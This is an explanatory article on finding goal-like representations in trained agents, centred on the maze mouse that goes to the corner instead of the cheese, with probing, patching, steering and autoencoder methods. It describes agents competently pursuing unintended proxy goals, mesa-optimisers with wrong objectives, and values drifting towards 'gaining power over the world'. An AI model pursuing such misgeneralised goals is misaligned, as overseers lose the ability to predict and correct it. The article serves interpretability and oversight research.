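# Detecting and measuring multiple goal-like representations in trained agents

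## What is a goal inside a trained network, and how is it looked for?

A neural network trained to act, in a game or on a computer desktop, can behave as if it were pursuing one or more outcomes. Nobody programs these goals directly. Training gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, so researchers have to find out afterwards which goals it learned. They can observe its behaviour or look for the goals in its internal activity. The second approach is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It matters to AI safety researchers because two systems with different goals can behave identically throughout testing.

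In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse on computer-generated mazes using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" therefore required the same moves and earned the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and ran competently to the corner.

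The mouse is a policy network, a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. The observation is a picture of the maze, 64 pixels by 64, and the actions are moving in one of the four directions or standing still. At some square the output might be 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for no move. The network computes these probabilities in layers. Each intermediate number is an activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector, written h below. In an image-processing layer, the activations are arranged in channels, which are grids that each cover the whole picture. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network closely related to this mouse, at a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Activations change with every picture,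 while the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training is over.

The mouse showed goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one in new situations, after training that did not separate the two. This differs from incompetence, such as bumping into walls in a new maze. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason for the distinction. If an agent predicts the results of its actions and then scores them, better predictions would reduce some of its incompetence. But if the scoring is wrong, they would also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

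Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for this kind of failure. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to build real skill, because otherwise it memorises sequences of moves. There also has to be a proxy, another objective that correlates with the reward during training but not later. The obvious remedy is to break that correlation. In a related game, the agent has to reach a coin that normally lies at the far right end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

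Still, "go to the corner" is a human description of what the mouse did, and other descriptions can fit the same runs. The agent in the coin game might have been heading right or towards the tall wall at the end. In another maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so the goal it had learned depended more on colour than on shape, which nobody could have known from the training runs.

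### Four things that people call a goal

A claim to have found "the goal" of a network can concern at least four different things.

A network that uses a picture of a maze to reach its target, the cheese, needs the cheese's position somewhere in its activations. But that position is a fact about the maze, like the position of the walls, and a network can encode it without going to the cheese.

A value is a number attached to an outcome, higher for better. The mouse networks contain one by construction, because their training method uses an actor, which gives the action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training procedure uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the actor and critic agree in the coin game. The critic's estimate was highest by the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of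 a coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the wall permeable. An actor in line with its critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This one carried on through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

With language models, values usually have to come from choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put pairs of outcomes ("You receive a pet parrot" is one) to 23 models and asked which of the two each model preferred. They then fitted a mean value μ and a variance σ² to every outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

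P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the means lie 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The fit summarises choices. Whether a matching quantity exists inside the model is a further matter, which the same researchers took up with probes.

A plan is a sequence of moves, such as up twice and then right. Plans change from maze to maze while the target stays the same, and the routes to the cheese and to the corner may share their first ten steps. An activation pattern that predicts the mouse's next few moves is therefore weak evidence about where it is heading.

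Finally, a goal can be a disposition, a regularity in behaviour with no claim about what lies behind it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the behavioural objective, meaning the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. The paper notes that arguably everything has one, even a bottle cap, which is optimal at behaving like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the idea less trivial by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The agent explanation averages over rewards the agent might be pursuing, and the device explanation averages over mechanical rules that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralisation then means that the agent earns little reward while its path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In a small grid world, the method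 assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that ran neatly to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a path that got stuck. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and it uses only behaviour.

Other writers draw different distinctions. In the essay *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo uses "values" for concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, "goals" for outcomes that instantiate those values, and "strategies" for ways of achieving those outcomes, though he acknowledges that motivations don't fit neatly into these categories. For work on networks, the more cautious term "goal-like representation" is useful. It means an internal pattern that carries information about an outcome towards which the agent's behaviour may be directed. Such a representation counts as a drive once interventions have shown that it pushes behaviour towards that outcome.

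### Internal target information

The alignment researcher Paul Colognese argues that an agent that reliably brings about some outcome must contain information about that outcome, which he calls internal target information. Such an agent selects actions that lead to the outcome over actions that don't, and the mechanism that selects them would have no basis for doing so without this information. Because the mechanism uses the information before the outcome happens, an overseer who could find and read it would learn which outcome the agent was working toward while there was still time to switch it off.

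The argument leaves open what form the information takes, which can be hard to identify even in a toy network. For example, a network with two hidden units could run a thermostat with a target T* of 20 degrees in a room at temperature T. One unit computes max(0, T* − T) and turns on the radiator when the room is too cold. The other computes max(0, T − T*) and turns on the air conditioning when it is too hot. The target appears in both units as a constant. If we double every weight and bias going into the hidden units and halve every weight coming out, the thermostat behaves the same, but the constant becomes 40, so a search for the number 20 would find nothing.

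A planner is harder still. Imagine a program that simulates every route through a maze, scores the place where the mouse would end up, and takes the route with the best score. Let the score be minus the distance between the mouse and a yellow star, counted in columns plus rows:

V = −(|x_mouse − x_star| + |y_mouse − y_star|).

The scoring function V reaches its maximum, zero, when the mouse is on the star. The goal "get to the star" is represented by the shape of the whole function, not by any single weight. To recover the goal, an overseer would have to isolate the scoring function inside the network, recognise what it is, and search for the inputs it scores highest.

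The information that stars are the target is fixed in this planner's weights. The planner works out the star's location afresh for each picture, such as column 4 in this maze, so the location shows up in activations, where it is much easier to detect. Most of the methods below work on activations, and they tend to find a target's location long before they identify it as a target.

The planner and the thermostat both have fixed objectives, which can be changed only by rewriting their weights. A retargetable agent takes its target from a variable, so changing the variable makes the same machinery pursue a different goal. A thermostat with a dial is retargetable, and so, to a large degree, is a language model that receives its task in a prompt. The distinction is less clear in practice because a fixed agent can also be redirected by changing its picture of the world. If the planner is given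 a false position for the star, it will send the mouse there with its objective unchanged. If someone instead swaps the scoring function's weights for the star's coordinates with those for a red gem's, the planner's picture of the world stays correct but its objective changes. Both edits send the mouse somewhere new, so its behavior alone may not show which one was made. Much of the experimental work is ambiguous in this way. When Mini and colleagues redirected their mouse by changing one activation, they may have changed where the network registers the cheese rather than what it pursues.

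### Several drives or one objective

Researchers also disagree about how many goals to expect. Filan (2023) introduced a podcast interview with the researcher Quintin Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

Pope and Alex Turner first worked out the theory behind this mishmash for people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decision-making that reinforcement builds and particular contexts activate. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the thoughts that led to that moment ("tell a joke", "go and see her") grow stronger and generalise. The result is a friendship shard, which influences decisions mainly when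 friends are around.

Applied to the mouse, the account is roughly that reward arrives when cheese is close by and also when the mouse is in the upper right of the maze. Training strengthens the computations that were active at those moments, some of which respond to visible cheese and others to an open path towards the corner. There is no reason for one set to eliminate the other, so one would expect both to survive, with the stronger influence depending on the layout of the maze. Turner goes further in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, where he calls it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles, on reflection, on optimising a single familiar quantity.

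Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Training is an optimiser in this sense, and it may produce a network that is one too. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might reliably go to the doors or reliably go to whatever is red. In either case it has one objective, and the worry is that it will be the wrong one. A shard theorist would be more likely to expect the agent to have some pull towards doors and some towards red things.

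Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming a network that performs search will have a coherent objective. They think the assumption is reasonable, but they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

Ngo describes how an agent could go from many values to few, even if it doesn't use search at the start. The agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. An AI that began with curiosity, a liking for more tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might end up valuing "gaining power over the world". Two pressures act on this process, one towards simplicity and one towards keeping the values the agent already has. Ngo is sympathetic to talk of shards but thinks it overlooks that bargaining among them could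 produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power.

A reader of the essay objected that an agent which cares about X, Y and Z has no reason to rewrite itself to care about some W that summarises them. It could use W as a shortcut and keep checking it against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that the old values are often too vague to settle what to do when they conflict, so an agent that wants an answer has to replace them with something clearer. The disagreement depends on whether such vagueness affects a trained network. The objector's agent could instead add up its separate values and choose the option with the larger total. There isn't much evidence yet about which of these happens.

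Mazeika and colleagues' results on language models fit the unified view best. The larger the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). But a good fit can't show that a model stores only one goal. If a model has two separate drives that each add points to an outcome, the total is also a utility function, and the choices will fit it perfectly. Counting goals therefore requires evidence from inside the network. The researchers also averaged each choice over both orders of the options, which removes one kind of dependence on context before the fitting. Against the unified view, Mini and colleagues concluded that their mouse pursued more than one goal depending on the maze, but they studied a small network in a small environment.

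### Five methods

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the current target, from activations. To make one, a researcher runs the network on a large number of inputs, records the vector h at a chosen layer each time, and labels each vector with the property: cheese on the left, say, or cheese on the right. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which computes

softmax(Wh + b).

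W is a table of numbers with one row for each label. Multiplying it by h gives every label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and b shifts the scores up or down. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training adjusts W and b until the right labels get high probability, while the network under study stays frozen. Researchers then test the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it. If the probe does clearly better on them than always guessing the most common label, the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations, whether or not the network uses the information.

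Researchers deliberately limit these probes to weighted sums, because a powerful enough probe could recover the cheese's position from almost any layer. The picture of the maze already contains that position, and no later layer can contain more information about it than the picture does. A linear probe succeeds only where the information is easily accessible, and even then it needs controls, such as a comparison with an untrained network. Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to predict the fitted μ and σ² of an outcome from a language model's activations. The bigger the model, the closer the probes came to matching the fit based on choices alone, which suggests that something like a value is present inside the model.

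The difference vector can be computed from just one matched pair of runs. Turner, who supervised the maze study, describes running the network on two observations that are identical except that only one contains cheese, then subtracting the activations without cheese from the activations with cheese at one layer. What the two runs share, such as the walls and the mouse's position, should largely cancel, leaving a direction in activation space associated with the presence of cheese.

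In activation patching, or resampling, the researcher replaces activations in one run of the network with those from another run and watches the output. Mini and colleagues used it to test whether certain channels carried the cheese's location. They ran the network on maze A but replaced those channels' activations with the ones from maze B. If the channels carry only the location, activations from a maze B with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, however different the walls, and activations from a maze B with cheese elsewhere should send the mouse towards that place. The same-place swap is the control needed to distinguish the effect of the cheese's location from the effect of disturbing the network.

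Steering means adding to, scaling or setting activations during a run in order to change behaviour. With a difference vector v, the edit is h′ = h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts. Turner's team computed a "cheese minus no cheese" vector once, with the mouse at its starting square, and applied it everywhere in the maze. At the starting square, subtracting v from the activations with cheese gives the activations without cheese by definition, but this is not guaranteed at other squares. Researchers can also choose an edit by hand, without a second run. Mini and colleagues set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. But steering can push a network into states that no real input would produce. Turner reports that very large coefficients turned the mouse's action probabilities into nonsense.

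Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when they don't know which features to look for. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. A standard version computes feature strengths f = max(0, Uh + c) from the activations h, then reconstructs the activations as Df + d. Each column of D is one dictionary entry, and U, c and d are also learned. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the feature strengths, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has activations. After training, a researcher looks at which inputs make a feature strong and names it accordingly, for example "cheese nearby". The name is a guess that patching or steering can test.

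### An invented example

All the numbers here are made up. A mouse stands at a junction and can turn left or right. The corner always lies to the right, and in training so does the cheese. The layer under study has only two activations. For a probe, a researcher places the cheese on either side and records four runs:

| Cheese | Activations h |
|---|---|
| left | (3, 1) |
| left | (2, 0) |
| right | (1, 3) |
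| right | (0, 2) |

Suppose training gives the probe b = (0, 0) and a W with rows (1, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "right". For the run with h = (3, 1), the scores are 2 and −2, and softmax gives "left" a probability of 0.98. On a held-out run with h = (1, 2), where the cheese is on the right, the scores are −1 and 1. The probe gives "right" a probability of 0.88, so the side of the cheese is decodable from h.

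If the runs (3, 1) and (1, 3) came from the same maze with only the cheese moved, the difference vector is left minus right, v = (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2). Adding v to the held-out run to steer it towards the left gives (1, 2) + (2, −2) = (3, 0).

The mouse's action then depends on the rest of the network. For example, network A uses the first activation as its score for turning left and the second as its score for turning right. Network B has a score of 0 for left and uses the sum of both activations as its score for right. Both networks use softmax to turn the scores into action probabilities.

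| Edit to the held-out run | h | Probe: cheese on the right | A turns right | B turns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| add half of v | (2, 1) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| add all of v | (3, 0) | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In training, with the cheese always on the right, A and B both favour the right turn. The probe works equally well on both because they share the layer it reads. Only the edit distinguishes A, which follows the cheese, from B, which heads right wherever the cheese is. The edit doesn't affect B's turn because v leaves the sum of the two activations unchanged.

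Patching works here too, and shows why the control matters. Replacing both activations in the run (1, 3) with those of (3, 1) lowers A's probability of turning right from 0.88 to 0.12 and leaves B's at 0.98. Replacing only the first activation changes h to (3, 3). A's probability is then 0.5, and B's rises slightly, from 0.98 to above 0.99, even though B's choice doesn't depend on where the cheese is. An SAE might describe the same layer with three features, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The run (3, 1) is then 2 × (1, 0) + (1, 1). The first two directions track the side of the cheese, and the third would be something the researcher hadn't thought to label.

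### What a finding has to answer

In this example, the probe shows that the information is present for both A and B. A positive result means that the layer contains a candidate goal, or goal-like representation.

The network uses the representation in A but not in B, and no improvement to the probe would reveal this difference. Finding it requires intervening on the activations, by patching or steering, and checking that the behaviour moves towards the outcome in question and doesn't merely get worse. A representation that passes this test can be called a drive.

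A goal can influence behaviour without prevailing when it conflicts with another. Suppose network C is like A, except that it adds a constant 3 to the score for turning right, which acts as a standing pull towards the corner. When the cheese is on the right, at (1, 3), C turns left with a probability below 0.01. When the cheese is on the left, at (3, 1), that probability rises to 0.27. The cheese therefore affects C's behaviour, and any patching experiment would detect the effect, but the mouse still goes to the corner most of the time. If the constant were 1 instead of 3, C would turn left towards the cheese in the same maze with a probability of 0.73. The degree to which one drive determines behaviour when it conflicts with another is its dominance, and a measurement of dominance holds only over a stated range of situations.

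## What did a maze-solving agent show about two goals in one network?

The mouse that ran to the corner was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese placed at random within a square block at the top right of the maze. Networks trained with wider blocks did better when the cheese could be anywhere, though they still used location as a proxy until the block was quite large. At intermediate block sizes, a network goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini and colleagues examined the inside of the network trained with a 5×5 block to find what produced each behaviour. To their knowledge, nobody had located a goal representation in a trained policy network before.

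The network has 3.5 million parameters, or weights, and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small patch of the previous layer and uses the same weights at every position, so its channels keep the layout of the picture. The agent trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run.

The mazes contain no loops, so only one shortest route joins any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. Its routes to the cheese and to the top right corner therefore begin together, and in many mazes they split at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In other mazes the cheese is on the way to the corner, so the mouse's path doesn't show which of the two it was heading for.

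### Predicting which way the mouse turns

Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the 5×5 block, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so any account of the mouse's choices has to be right more often than that to beat always guessing "cheese".

They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

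P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)).

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Fitting sets a and the three weights b. All three weights came out negative, so increasing any of these distances made the mouse less likely to get the cheese. On held-out mazes the formula was right 82.4% of the time, reducing the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. No formula could be right every time, because the mouse samples its moves from a probability distribution, so two runs in the same maze can end differently.

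The distance from the cheese to the corner contributes most to the accuracy of the predictions. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two measurements lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. In training the mouse found cheese only near the corner, so cheese near the corner probably resembles what earned it reward. The distance from the decision square to the corner had no predictive value on its own. That is a little odd if the mouse was weighing the two destinations against each other, although a measurement can be useless alone and still help in combination.

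More surprisingly, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the regression had taken account of the number of steps between them. Training discounts later rewards, so the choice of an agent that simply maximised them would depend on steps and not on straight-line distance. If the cheese were two squares away but behind a wall, and the mouse needed 20 steps to reach it, only the 20 steps would matter. The wall would not hide the cheese, since the network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it. A shard theorist would expect this kind of dependence on context.

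The evidence for this trigger is weaker than for the other two effects. Steps and straight-line distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two measurements are this closely correlated, a regression can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily, and may even reverse a sign. The researchers refitted their model on 2,000 random splits of the data, and the signs for these three measurements never reversed. They also had a direct comparison for steps, in which a longer route to the cheese made the mouse far less likely to go for it when the straight-line distances were held fixed. They relied on the regression for straight-line distance, and they state that conclusion more cautiously.

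They also repeated the regression on the 13 networks with blocks from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights on steps and on the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. So a perceptual trigger is plausible for this mouse but doubtful in general. The cheese's distance from the corner may be better evidence that the layout of the picture matters. Used as the only predictor, it gave 77.3% accuracy when measured in a straight line and 73.2% when measured in steps.

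### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

For the mouse to go to the cheese, information about the cheese's position has to reach the network's output. Mini and colleagues looked for that information about halfway through the network, at the layer with 128 channels. They put the cheese in different places in the same maze and compared each channel's grid of activations by eye, without training a probe. In channel 55, the positive activations appear wherever the cheese is. Ten other channels also follow the cheese, and the researchers call all 11 the cheese-tracking channels. Each grid is 16 by 16 and the maze is 25 by 25, so one activation covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction.

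This is a redundant goal-like representation, since several channels carry the same information. To test whether it affects behaviour, the researchers patched the 11 channels with activations from other mazes. In 200 mazes, they checked whether this changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square. In another test on 30 mazes, they measured the average change in action probabilities across all open squares and compared it with the change from patching 11 randomly chosen channels.

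| Channels patched | What was measured | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking | likeliest action at the decision square changes | 11% of mazes | 40% of mazes |
| 11 cheese-tracking | average change in action probabilities | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random | average change in action probabilities | 0.60% | 0.54% |

(In the 30-maze test, "elsewhere" means any random maze.)

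The gap between 11% and 40% is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's position. If they carried only position, the 11% would be close to zero, so they also carry other information about the maze. The remaining 60% of mazes are harder to interpret, because moving the cheese may not change the correct turn at the fork, and a mouse already heading for the corner wouldn't be expected to change course when distant cheese moves.

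The second test gave weaker evidence. As expected, patching the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the patched values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and random channels showed no such increase. But the difference was small. Another problem is that even the same-place swap disturbed behaviour more in the cheese-tracking channels (0.88%) than any swap did in the random ones. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest they may have picked channels with a large influence on the output in general. The measure may also understate the effect, because it averages over every open square, and in most corridors the mouse has little to decide.

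Neither measure shows where the patched mouse ends up, so the evidence for that comes from drawn examples in mazes of many sizes. When the activations came from a maze with cheese in the top right, the mouse typically behaved as if the cheese were there. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, it still mostly went to the top right. An unedited mouse also often doesn't go to cheese far from the top right corner, so the patch seems to have changed where the network represented the cheese without making the cheese more attractive.

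### Moving the target by hand

Mini and colleagues tested the same idea without a second maze. They chose a point on channel 55's grid, set the activation there to +5.5, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese. They had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on a single maze.

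To measure the effect over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and calculated how readily the mouse would walk straight there. Their score for a route of t steps is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

If a route has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mouse follows the whole route 22% of the time. The score is the fourth root of that probability, or 0.68. Taking the root makes long and short routes comparable, but it means the score isn't the chance of arriving.

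In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a weaker setting of +1.0 in each. The difference compounds with each step. On a route of 20 steps, a score of 0.647 means the mouse completes the route without a wrong step about once in 6,000 attempts, and 0.695 means about once in 1,400. The mouse arrives more often than these odds suggest, because it can still get there after pausing or doubling back. The edits influence where the mouse goes but fall well short of full control.

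Squares far from the path between the starting point and the top right corner were the hardest to steer the mouse to. The unedited mouse is also least likely to visit those squares, and the edit raised the score at every distance from the path. So the mouse still tends towards the top right while the edit changes the apparent position of the cheese, as one would expect if the two influences were at least partly separate.

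### Two vectors, each with an effect in one direction

The cheese vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese. When Mini and colleagues subtracted it in 100 mazes, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking.

Adding the vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more strongly, as it should have if the vector controlled a general interest in cheese. Mini and colleagues favour the explanation that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place. Adding it would then do nothing because the network already detects the cheese that is there. In two mazes that they illustrate, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese. In a third it didn't, so the explanation is only approximate. The vector from one maze also worked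 in another, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, a restriction that wouldn't be expected if the vector controlled a general interest in cheese.

The cheese vector therefore seems mostly to change how the network represents the maze, not what the mouse pursues. It keeps the mouse from detecting a particular piece of cheese but doesn't change its attraction to cheese in general.

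Turner also looked for a vector for the other destination, the top right corner. His colleague Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to the very corner of the grid. Turner therefore opened a corridor to that corner in one maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. He then added the difference to the activations in the original maze. The unedited mouse sometimes settles in a dead end well below the corner, but with the vector added, it went all the way to the corner. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

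| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| cheese | no effect on cheese-seeking | mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| top-right | mouse more often goes to the corner | almost no effect |

The way the vectors are constructed might explain both rows. Each is the difference between the network's activations in a maze with some feature and in the same maze without it. A vector might then have an effect only when it removes a feature the maze has, such as the cheese, or adds one it lacks, such as an open path to the top-right corner. On this account, the top-right vector, like the cheese vector, changes how the network represents the maze, by supplying the activations that normally go with such a path. Mini and colleagues propose something closer to a motive, suggesting that the network tracks the corner's priority and that adding the vector raises it.

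The vector's transfer between mazes doesn't settle the question. The vector computed in Turner's first maze worked well in a second. In another maze, it produced something more like "go up and then right", and the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. A vector from a very small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large one, which suggests that the vector encodes a position as well as, or instead of, a general goal of reaching the corner. It isn't purely local either, since that would make the transfer between mazes with different walls hard to explain.

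When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had half expected the edits to interfere with each other, since the network had not been trained with either. The lack of interference is mild evidence that the activations behind the two behaviours are separable at this layer. The evidence would be stronger if the edits had pulled the mouse in opposite directions, but both favour the corner.

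Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and it worked on nearly all of them. Turner had predicted with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven of the 14. The network with a 1×1 block never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to subtract, and the 2×2 network does so too rarely for a clear result.

### How good is the case for two goals?

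Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". Their evidence is stronger for the cheese than for the corner. They traced the cheese to particular channels, patched those channels, with a control, and redirected the mouse by editing them. By these tests, the cheese representation is a drive. Their evidence for the corner is the mouse's behaviour and a vector spread over all 32,768 activations of a layer. They identified no corner-tracking channels, so they could not run the same patching test.

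The network may have no separate activation pattern for the corner. The cheese's position shows up in the activations because it varies, but the corner stays in roughly the same part of the picture. A tendency to go there could be stored in the weights, like the target temperature in the thermostat, and never appear as a pattern that moves around a grid. The search by eye for channels that follow an object would miss it.

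When Mini and colleagues put real cheese on a square, the mouse was more likely to go there than under any of their edits. They infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. They are probably right, but the comparison can't prove it, because the edits are crude. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations at natural strengths, which raising a single number per channel imitates poorly, even in the right channels. The channels may be dedicated to cheese partly because the maze has only one kind of object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up on a key-collecting agent, reports shared channels instead of dedicated ones.

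Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked more closely at the corner. They gave hand-picked mazes to a maze network from the same family and recorded its action probabilities. In a maze with no cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of over 80%. This could have been a habit of going up, so they tried a maze in which the way forward began with a step to the left. The mouse went left with a probability of 96%. It appears to choose whichever move leads towards the corner, rather than having a fixed preference for one direction.

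The researchers also used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input picture that most affect the output. When the cheese was in the bottom left, far from the top right corner, the map showed only a faint response to it, and the mouse moved right with a probability of 69%. In a maze where the cheese and the top right boundary were equally far away, the map showed a strong response around the cheese, but the mouse set off in the opposite direction. A saliency map can therefore show that the output is sensitive to something without showing whether the mouse is attracted to it.

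The last maze suggested that the corner might only be a subgoal that the mouse visits on its way to the cheese, which would mean it has just one final goal. To test this, Trim and Grayston started the mouse in the corner, with the cheese at the bottom left. If the corner was only a subgoal, the mouse should have headed for the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of under 10%. The corner doesn't look like a subgoal here, but each of these tests used a single maze, so we can't tell how typical the results are.

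The researchers made less progress inside the network. None of the channels they examined in the early layers responded specifically to the cheese. But when they grouped the positions in the first layer by their activations across all 64 channels, some groups did correspond to the cheese, and others to the mouse, the paths and the bends in the walls. Information can therefore be present in a layer even when no single channel is specific to it. The same grouping method failed at the deeper layer that contains channel 55, and the researchers left most of what they saw there uninterpreted. They found channels that tracked the cheese but no representation of the corner.

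"The corner" may not be the right name for the second outcome, because in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. The regression predicts only whether the mouse gets the cheese, so it groups those runs with the ones that end in the top right. The fact that layout predicts the choice also doesn't show how many goals there are, since two goals active at different times and one goal with two terms could both produce that result. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a later study of maze agents choosing between coloured shapes, found that a single score per object correctly predicted the more popular of two objects in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

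## Are several goals stored separately or in the same units?

The mouse's mazes contain only one kind of object, so we can't tell from its cheese channels whether a second kind would have its own channels. This matters for locating a goal by finding the unit that represents it. A unit here is either a channel or a neuron, which is one position in a layer's vector of activations. If two goals share a unit, editing it can affect both.

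### Three possible layouts

Suppose an agent's current target is a blue, green or red key. A layer could represent the target in at least three ways, shown here with invented activations.

| Layout | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| dedicated units | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| level code | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| overlapping directions | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

With dedicated units, each target has its own unit. If the first unit represents blue, a probe that reads only that unit can recognise blue but can't tell green from red. Ablating a unit means setting its activation to zero or to its average, so that it no longer carries information. Ablating the first unit should remove the representation of the blue target and leave the other two intact.

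In a level code, one unit represents all the targets, each with a different activation level. A probe can identify all three targets from this activation, h, for example with scores of 0 for blue, h − 1.5 for green and 2h − 4 for red. But a linear probe trained only to separate green from everything else will fail, because it has a single threshold and green's level lies between the other two. Ablation is also misleading. If the rest of the network uses the same scores as the probe, setting the unit to zero gives blue a probability of 81% instead of removing the goal signal.

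When directions overlap, each target is a pattern across several units, and the patterns aren't at right angles to each other. A linear probe that reads both units separates all three targets. Ablating the second unit makes green and red identical but doesn't affect blue. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) give one common explanation for such sharing in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*: a network may have to represent more things than it has room for.

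An SAE should handle these layouts differently. When directions overlap, its large dictionary can hold a separate feature for each target. In a level code, the targets share one direction and differ only in strength, so one feature can reconstruct all of them. The penalty on feature strengths does not favor splitting that feature, because three features pointing the same way would incur the same penalty.

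### An agent that collects keys

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis on an agent that plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection as the mouse's. In a full level, the agent has to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, each of which opens a lock, before it can reach a gem. The network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the mouse's, and it mastered the game after about 800 million training steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

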